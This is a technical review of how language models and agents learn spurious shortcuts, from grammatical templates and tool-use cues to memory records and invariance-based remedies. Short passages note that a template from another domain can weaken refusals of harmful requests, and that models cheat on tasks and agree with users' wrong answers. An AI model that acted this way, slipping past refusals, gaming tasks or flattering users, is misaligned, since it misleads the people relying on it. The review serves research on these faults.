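Shaib and colleagues recommend that developers test for links between templates and domains, and that they vary the grammar of the training data within each domain. Variety alone may not be enough, because if geography questions used ten templates that no other domain used, each template would still identify the domain with certainty. The link disappears only if each template is equally common in every domain, so that $P(t\mid d) = P(t)$ and the template gives no information about the domain.

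The study did not test this remedy, which Zewe describes as future work. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) gives it some support, citing research from 2022 that found more varied grammar in training data improved generalisation and reduced reliance on shallow rules.

Shaib and colleagues also report that a template from another domain can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The closest follow-up so far is *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which found that refusals in 16 models depended partly on grammatical form, and that more varied phrasing in the training data largely reduced this dependence.

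Rephrasing a question can help too. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) took mathematics questions that models had answered wrongly and rewrote them using templates from correctly answered questions. The models often got the new versions right. These versions were also grammatically simpler, so familiarity with the template may not explain the improvement.

No one appears to have published a rebuttal or direct replication of the study. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the models they tested are now old, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

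## Agents that call tools on an irrelevant cue

A language model becomes an *agent* when it can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and use the results. A shortcut can then cause an unnecessary action, even if the final answer is right. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a shortcut by adding an irrelevant cue to all the training questions that called for a web search. The trained model then often searched the web when a maths problem contained the cue.

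### Learning from a reward

Next-token training gives the model a target for every token. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of which tools the model used.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a factual question, four with a web search and four without. Three of the attempts with a search are correct, but only one of the others is. Training raises the probability of every token in the four correct attempts and lowers that of every token in the four wrong ones, so searching becomes more likely overall. Searching more is right for this question, but the update can make the model search in response to any feature of the prompt.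 If every factual question contains the same cue, the model may learn to search because of the cue.

The reward also does little to discourage useless searches. If π(T | x) is the probability that the model chooses tool T for the prompt x, the chance of earning the reward is

$$P(R=1\mid x)=\sum_T \pi(T\mid x)\,P(R=1\mid x,T)$$

If the model solves a maths problem 90% of the time with or without a search, its expected reward is 0.9 either way. But next-token training on worked solutions would penalise a search that the solutions don't contain.

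Unlike in pretraining, the model's own actions determine its training data. If a model attempts each question eight times and searches 95% of the time, it will search in every attempt on about 66% of questions. Those questions have no attempts without a search for comparison, so training on them can't reveal that the search was unnecessary.

### Separating the cue from the need

Yang and colleagues used 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. In each training run, they added one cue to all the questions of one kind and none of the other. Three cues suggested searching: a label that looked like a web-index entry, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, including the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once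 per cue for 30 steps.

With a search cue on every factual question, the subject of the question and the cue predict equally well whether a search will pay off. Only the subject still does so when the cue appears on a maths problem. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the model each maths problem with and without the cue. They call a tool choice spurious if the cue makes it much more likely and the tool doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer. The table shows how often the model searched on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems:

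| Cue in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

When the model was trained on the same questions without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the wording of the cues was not enough to cause the searches. But even the strongest cue left about 60% of the maths problems without a search, so the subject of the question still had more influence than the cue.

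The web-index label led to searches on 40% of GSM8K problems but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. A test that checked only final answers would hardly have detected this shortcut. The answer-tag instruction led to searches on 9.5% of the same problems but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. The searches can't explain the whole drop, so the instruction must also have affected the model in some other way.

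A needless search mostly wastes time and money, but an agent that can also send messages or make purchases could do more harm. The forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a more serious version of the problem, in which features that accompany helpful and harmless behaviour in training stop doing so in deployment. A model that has learned to pursue those features could then choose harmful actions.

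### When a cue takes hold

The programming cues had much less effect. After the model was trained with them on maths problems, they raised its Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points. The cue with the largest effect also raised Python use on the same questions by 4.1 points in a model trained without it, so training added only about one point.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to task competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. In their view, the model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool reliably.

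"Competence" may not be quite the right word, since the model already solved about 90% of GSM8K problems before this training. A simpler explanation is that training links a cue to a tool only if attempts with the tool earn more reward than attempts without it, and Python may not have offered that advantage. Data on how often the model used Python on maths problems would help to test this, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

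The researchers also swapped the cues. When the search cues accompanied maths problems, Python use on factual questions again barely changed. When the programming cues accompanied factual questions, they perfectly predicted when a search was needed, and the model learned to search. Yet adding those cues to maths problems raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. The meaning of a cue therefore affects whether the model adopts it, even when its correlation with the reward is the same.

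In another test, Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the answer-tag cue that were factual. At 80%, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. At 80%, a fifth of the training questions with the cue were maths problems. These counterexamples may have had little effect because an unnecessary search still earns the full reward if the answer is correct.

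### Penalising unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to judge each tool call separately. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, decides whether a competent model would need the tool to answer the question. The total reward is then

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-0.5\times(\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

The tool-necessity reward penalises unnecessary tool calls but adds nothing for necessary ones. Two unnecessary searches cancel the reward for a correct answer.

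With the penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, even when the cue was present. Its accuracy on problems with the cue rose from 49–56% to 55–59% on DeepMath and from 82–86% to 92–93% on GSM8K.

However, Yang and colleagues report these results only for maths problems, where searching is never needed. A model that had stopped searching altogether would have the same search rate on these problems, so we also need to know whether the tested model still searches for facts it doesn't know. The judge could make this worse if it counts a search as unnecessary because a stronger model would know the answer.

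In *Diversity Over Frequency*, which studies agents that inspect images, rewarding tool use for its own sake made the agent call its tools almost constantly, with little extra benefit.

### Feature strength

More generally, experiments from 2026 tested which of two features a model learns when both predict the training labels equally well. They used 37 features of text, including its language, its tone and whether it contains false claims.

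Each experiment trained a classifier on two classes of text that differed in two features. For example, one class might be code with Spanish text and the other English prose, so the classifier could separate them by language or by the presence of code. It was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, and it classified them by language.

For two features A and B, let D(A, B) be the average log-odds that the classifier gives to the label indicated by A on such conflicting texts. A positive value means that A wins. The *strength* s of each feature is a number chosen so that, as nearly as possible,

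$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

for all pairs. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the classifier should favour the label indicated by language with log-odds of 5, or about 148 to 1.

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time and predicted its result from the other pairs. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, they predicted the correct winner for 92% of pairs, and the strengths explained 74% of the variation in D. For *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations, the figures were 96% and 85%.

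A simplified calculation shows why strengths work so well for probes. Suppose one feature moves a text's representation by u or −u, and the other by v or −v. The training classes are then centred on u + v and −(u + v), so the probe scores texts along the direction u + v. For a conflicting text at u − v, the score is

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v)=\|u\|^2-\|v\|^2$$

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the representation further. This explains fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuning can change the representation. Probing and fine-tuning ranked the features only moderately alike (rank correlation 0.63).

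Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies is therefore likely to learn a different feature if that feature coincides with lying in its training data. When one of the two kinds of conflicting text was added to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, classifiers labelled the other kind correctly in 69% of pairs. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes.

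A single number per feature doesn't fully predict what a model learns. In one experiment, the model learned mood when the confident texts were also cheerful, but learned confidence when they were sad. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label.

Strength could explain why the search cues worked better than the programming cues, but these experiments did not use reinforcement learning or agents. The training method may also matter. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

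### Training a model to agree with itself

Further training may weaken or entrench a shortcut that a model has already learned. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this for consistency training in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training makes a model's outputs more similar across different samples or versions of a prompt. It needs few or no human labels because the model's own outputs or internal representations serve as targets.

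In one experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They selected positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't, so both the mention of ambiance and the opinions in a review predicted its sentiment. The test set contained 4,279 reviews that reversed this pattern. Africa and Mani measured how often each model still relied on the mention of ambiance, then applied consistency training and measured again.

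Consistency training had no reliable effect on the shortcut, weakening it in only half of 173 runs. Five of the methods train the model on its own answers, for example the most confident of three. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, their average effects on reliance on ambiance ranged from a 3.9-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase.

The other two methods compare a plain prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue. Matching the model's outputs for the two prompts reduced reliance on ambiance by 13.2 points on average, and matching its internal representations increased it by 9.5 points. With 20 runs per method, neither result was statistically significant. The largest models more often became less reliant on the shortcut, but there were only ten runs with these models.

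Consistency alone can't show which feature is correct, because a model that relies on the word "ambiance" can give the same answer every time it reads a given review. The reviews used for consistency training were probably selected in the same way as the first set. If so, both features would indicate the same label in those reviews too.

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. If 60% of a model's answers follow a shortcut and the score is unrelated to it, 60% of the selected answers will follow it. In their experiments, the scores were mostly only weakly related to the faults.

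Consistency training did affect other learned faults. It reduced cheating on tasks in 63% of runs, but reduced agreement with users' wrong answers in only 25%.

### Correlations in an agent's memory

An agent can also pick up a shortcut without any change to its weights. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines the effects of accidental correlations in these records.

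In a simulated household, agents that went to the fridge first usually succeeded, because cooling an object requires the fridge and agents often succeeded at cooling tasks. The correlation between visiting the fridge first and success was 0.62, but fell to 0.03 once the researchers accounted for the type of task. An agent that retrieves records of these attempts may go to the fridge even when it needs to heat something. If it then succeeds for another reason, it stores one more record linking the fridge with success.

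The benchmark contains 21,972 accidental correlations of this kind from household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Some come from confounding by a common cause, either recorded or unrecorded, and others from selection bias in the records. Grunenwald and colleagues studied both mechanisms in text classification.

In one study, researchers inserted misleading records into four memory systems and measured how often the agents' reasoning followed them. With the language model Qwen3.6-27B, the AriGraph memory system raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 52% to 86%. But the agent followed the accidental correlations in the misleading records in 46–77% of cases, depending on the correlations' origin, compared with 7–16% without memory. Some increase is unavoidable because an agent without memory never sees these records.

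Their remedy, CAMEL, changes how the agent stores and retrieves records. Each record has a vector that represents its content. CAMEL subtracts the average vector $\mu^{(s)}$ of the records written during the same step s of a task:

$$\tilde h_m=h_m-\mu^{(s)}$$

Suppose two records from one step have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1). Subtracting their average, (5, 0), removes the part they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). CAMEL also stores records based on how new they are, regardless of whether the task succeeded, which is meant to prevent selection bias. During retrieval, it identifies directions in which the vectors vary more between steps than within them, and lowers the rank of records that depend on those directions.

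The table gives averages over the four kinds of task for two of the memory systems, using Llama 4 Maverick as the language model. The last two columns also average over the three origins:

| Memory system | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with CAMEL | Follows accidental correlation | Follows it with CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | 67.6% | 77.2% | 48.7% | 29.6% |
| AriGraph | 63.5% | 73.6% | 57.4% | 37.9% |

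CAMEL reduced reliance on accidental correlations by roughly a third. Although it is presented as a test of causal invariance, it never checks whether a record's relation to success changes between tasks. It assumes that whatever the records from one step have in common is irrelevant. This can be wrong because the records may all show, for example, that the agent is cooling an object, which helps determine the right action. Ordinary accuracy rose by about ten points, which suggests that CAMEL removed more distracting than useful information on these tasks.

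The researchers planted the misleading records themselves, so the results don't show how quickly such records would accumulate in normal use. They also followed agents for several steps after a misleading retrieval. Accuracy fell in the later steps and sometimes partly recovered, depending on the memory system and the task.

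## Comparing reasoning and answers across contexts

A model can give the same answer every time and still rely on a shortcut. In *Against All Likelihood*, an essay dated 2 December 2026, Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), nevertheless proposes treating agreement as a sign of truth if it holds across different contexts. The essay is a sketch without experiments, but other recent studies have tested some of its assumptions.

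### Probability and truth

Lopez-Paz argues that a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery, and any falsehood becomes probable if it is repeated often enough in the training text. If a corpus repeatedly gave Berlin as the capital of France, a model could lower its loss by answering "Berlin".

Suppose one website supplies 90% of the sentences about the French capital and says "Berlin", while nine smaller sources say "Paris". Training on the pooled text favours Berlin by nine to one, but giving each source one vote favours Paris by the same margin. People would also reject "Berlin" if newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias all contradicted it.

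Neither answer is strictly invariant here, because the sources disagree. The example instead supports weighting sources equally, and the result then depends on what counts as a source. If each page of the large website counted as a separate source, the answer would again be Berlin. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no general recipe for choosing environments. The essay takes its idea of truth from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all "admissible" changes of perspective. Nozick thought that science has to discover the facts and the admissible changes together.

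Loss and accuracy can also diverge without any false statements. On questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the correct one a probability of 51% is right every time, with an average loss of 0.67 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Another model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 49% on the tenth. Its average loss is lower, at 0.08 nats, but it gets one question in ten wrong.

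### Why IRM gained so little

IRM, an earlier attempt to use invariance, did no better than ordinary training (ERM) on the main benchmark. According to Lopez-Paz, this is because a label carries only a few bits of information, so many different rules fit the same labels, and because its two-level objective is hard to optimise.

A language model's output can give much more information than a label. When a classifier outputs "waterbird", we can't tell whether it recognised the bird. If a language model writes that it doesn't know the species but can see water, its answer reveals the shortcut. In IRM's terms, the written reasoning shows something about the representation as well as the final prediction.

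These reasons don't cover all of IRM's problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues identified the difficulty of having too few environments. Longer outputs would make up for this only if they ruled out some of the rules that are consistent with those environments.

### The proposed procedure

Lopez-Paz suggests looking for invariance when a model answers a question, not while it trains:

1. Take a question, such as what could explain a patient's symptoms.
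2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer. It might suggest a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Have the model answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
4. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the shared answer.

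The usual alternative is *self-consistency*, which samples several answers to one prompt and takes a majority vote. It varies only the random choices made during sampling, so it doesn't reveal influences that the prompt has on every sample. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) added context that should have made no difference to a pronoun-selection task. The added context shifted the models' choices substantially, and features such as the gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became the best predictors of those choices. Varying the context could expose such an influence, as long as the irrelevant feature varies too.

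The procedure can also return something that is not the conclusion of any single answer. Suppose the three specialists name three different diseases but all mention the same blood test. A vote on the diagnosis would have no winner, but the procedure would return the advice to do the test. This is less specific than a diagnosis, and Lopez-Paz warns that with too many contexts the common part may become vacuous.

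Unlike IRM, the procedure has no correct targets to compare with, so it can only check whether the model's answer stays the same. A model that outputs "Berlin" from every perspective passes, even if that answer is wrong.

### How much agreement is worth

Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing answers across them can reveal the effect of a framing, but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus. Lopez-Paz recommends using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to find such errors.

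Majority voting can lower accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent samples is right only 27% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

Reasoning makes agreement between wrong answers more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide:

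$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give answer a. If four out of six wrong answers are the same and the other two are unique, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems, so samples were more likely to agree on a mistake when the model made one. The increase persisted on problems that both modes often got wrong. With reasoning on, the models also made fewer mistakes, so voting did not become less useful overall.

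The closest experiment to Lopez-Paz's proposal that has appeared so far varied the prompts instead of only resampling. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, with eight attempts per problem and a majority vote. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

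independent attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6. Nitarach hoped to lower ρ by giving some attempts a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first.

The usual prompt solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two mixtures that gave the usual prompt the largest share of attempts solved 40 each, and an equal mixture of four strategies solved 38. Each mixture ran only once, so none of these differences is meaningful.

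Nitarach's explanation is that sampling had already made the errors uncorrelated, since every estimate of ρ was negative. But the formula for ρ compares each problem's results with their own average, so it simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whenever some attempts are right and some wrong. For eight attempts, that is −0.14 whatever the true correlation. A simpler explanation is that the alternative prompts were somewhat weaker, since none reliably beat the usual prompt when used for all eight attempts.

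The experiment tested only part of the proposal. It varied solution strategies, not perspectives, and counted final answers without comparing the reasoning. At least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45 of the problems, so correct answers often lost the vote, and a better way of choosing among the attempts could have solved more problems.

Using several models may help more, but the evidence is mixed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single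 model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These percentages measure different things because the 87% figure covers only models that had already failed and had a short list of options to choose from, while the 9.6% figure also counts cases in which the other model was right or inconsistent. Together they suggest that a second model often avoids the first one's mistakes, but that a tempting wrong answer can mislead many models at once.

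### Comparing the reasoning

When two answers disagree, Lopez-Paz wants the model to find where the reasoning behind them diverges. This requires the written reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer.

Models often acknowledge an influence in their thinking but not in their final answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models prompts with hints and searched their output for words that acknowledged the hints. Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Comparing only the explanations in final answers would therefore miss many of these influences.

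Comparing the reasoning may not be enough either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where the same model gave opposite answers to one question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer, and the difference was mainly in the final attribution. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed with its answer. For the other models, a search for what the two responses share would find nearly everything except the conclusion.

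Unfaithful reasoning matters less if the aim is only to detect a problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each explanation might look sensible, but comparing the answers shows that one must be wrong. Faithful reasoning is needed to find the cause of the contradiction and decide which answer to keep.

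### Whether more data would be enough

Lopez-Paz argues that a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution, because the world keeps producing new environments. This is his reply to the main objection he considers, that a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment and would need no separate principle of invariance.

That is true, but new environments are also a problem for invariance, because an answer that has held in every context so far may fail in the next one. A better reply uses the example of the false capital. Adding more text in the same proportions would leave "Berlin" just as probable. A larger model might learn which sources give "Berlin" and which give "Paris", but something would still have to determine which sources to trust.

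Tan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly. The models date from 2024, and the tests compared model sizes, not the range of environments in the data, but the results suggest that scale removes the easily noticed errors first.

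### Aligning updates across versions of a problem

Two training methods from 2026 also build environments for reasoning, but use them to change the model's weights. One is *Invariant Gradient Alignment*, which Cheng and colleagues compared with IRM on reasoning problems rewritten for four fields, including medicine and law. GPT-4.5 reduced 50,000 problems to diagrams of their logical steps, then wrote a version for each field. Filtering left 39,000 sets of four, and 80% of these were used for training.

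For each set, the method computes the gradient of the loss on every version. If $\bar g_d$ is the average gradient for weight d and $V_d$ its variance across the four fields, the update is

$$g_d=\bar g_d\,e^{-\tau V_d}$$

with τ = 0.5. If all four gradients are 1, the variance is zero and the update stays at 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, their average is also 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.14. The aim is to keep changes that help with the shared logic and suppress those that help only with one field's vocabulary. To save memory, the method then compresses the update into the small add-on matrices that it trains in place of the full weights.

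In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a gradient of length 1 has entries of about 0.0002. The variances of such small entries would leave the update practically unchanged. But accuracy fell by two to three points when Cheng and colleagues made τ much larger or smaller, so they presumably rescaled the gradients. Their published algorithm doesn't include this step.

They compared the method with eight others on LLaMA-2-7B. Three were forms of ordinary fine-tuning, two were IRM and its relative V-REx, and three were other ways of handling conflicting gradients. Pareto-GS, which looks for a compromise between the four fields, was the best of the eight. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy:

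| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Pareto-GS | Invariant Gradient Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level problems (ARB) | 65.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA 2.0) | 61.2% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| Admission-test reading (ReClor) | 70.3% | 72.7% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Unfamiliar areas of maths (MATH) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 65.8% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain over ERM remained when the method just averaged the four gradients, which is hard to explain. According to the paper, the ERM baseline was trained on the same rewritten problems, so the rewriting should not account for the gain. ERM also essentially averages the gradients of the four versions, so the two results should have been close. Either the grouping of the versions or the compression step has a large effect, or the runs differed in some other way.

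The variance term helped only when the versions had the same logic. With randomly paired problems, it lowered accuracy on the graduate-level problems from 75.1% to 73.6%. This supports the idea that disagreement between gradients is informative when the logic is held fixed.

The graduate-level test is also closer to the training data than it sounds. It counts as out-of-distribution because training excluded the benchmark's law and biology questions, but the rewritten problems include law, medicine and biology.

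To check for invariance directly, Cheng and colleagues measured how much a model's internal representation varied between versions of the same problem. The score was 0.142 for ERM and 0.031 for their method. They did not test IRM's condition, which is slightly different. The score also depends on scale, since halving every number in a representation would divide the score by four. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the loss separates into a shared part and a part due to shortcuts.

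### Training on wrong solutions

Developers who train a small model on a larger one's solutions usually discard those with a wrong final answer. *Learning from Mistakes* reports that keeping them can improve performance in subjects the solutions don't cover. The study used solutions from Qwen3-8B, half with correct final answers and half with wrong ones, to train five models, some smaller and some larger than Qwen3-8B, for 20 passes over the data.

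After training on maths solutions, the average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks were:

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

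Using wrong solutions gave better results than using correct ones, by about 12 points on average. In maths itself, the difference was small for most models and went in both directions. Using both kinds of solution worked about as well as using only wrong ones, so the gain did not come from leaving out the correct ones.

But many of the "wrong" maths solutions may have been right. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) to incorrect reference answers or to the grading program misreading the solution's answer. For solutions to MMLU, a set of questions on many subjects, the share was 23%. Training on wrong MMLU solutions raised maths scores only two points more than training on correct ones, so the benefit was largest where the fewest solutions seem to have been actually wrong. Gemini's labels may be unreliable, but another difference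 between the two groups, such as problem difficulty, could explain much of the result.

*Learning from Mistakes* interprets the gain through IRM, treating each kind of error as an environment. Training on varied errors would push the model towards reasoning that stays useful across all of them. The study did not test this interpretation. It used the ordinary loss on pooled solutions, and no experiment checked whether one output layer was optimal for every kind of error.

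The researchers also propose a weighting method, GLOW, which doesn't use the error categories either. It compares an example's loss with its loss one pass earlier and sets the weight to

$$w=\alpha\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

where Δ is the reduction in loss and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 12, an example whose loss has not changed gets about twice the weight of one whose loss has fallen by 0.1. On the mixed maths solutions, this raised the general reasoning scores by a further 0.4 to 2.0 points.

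The researchers' other explanation is that wrong solutions slow overfitting and keep the model less certain while it reasons. They did find that loss fell more slowly and the model was less certain, but both could happen without any invariant feature. Training on the same number of solutions while varying the number of kinds of error would help to separate the two explanations, since the variety of errors is central only to the IRM explanation.
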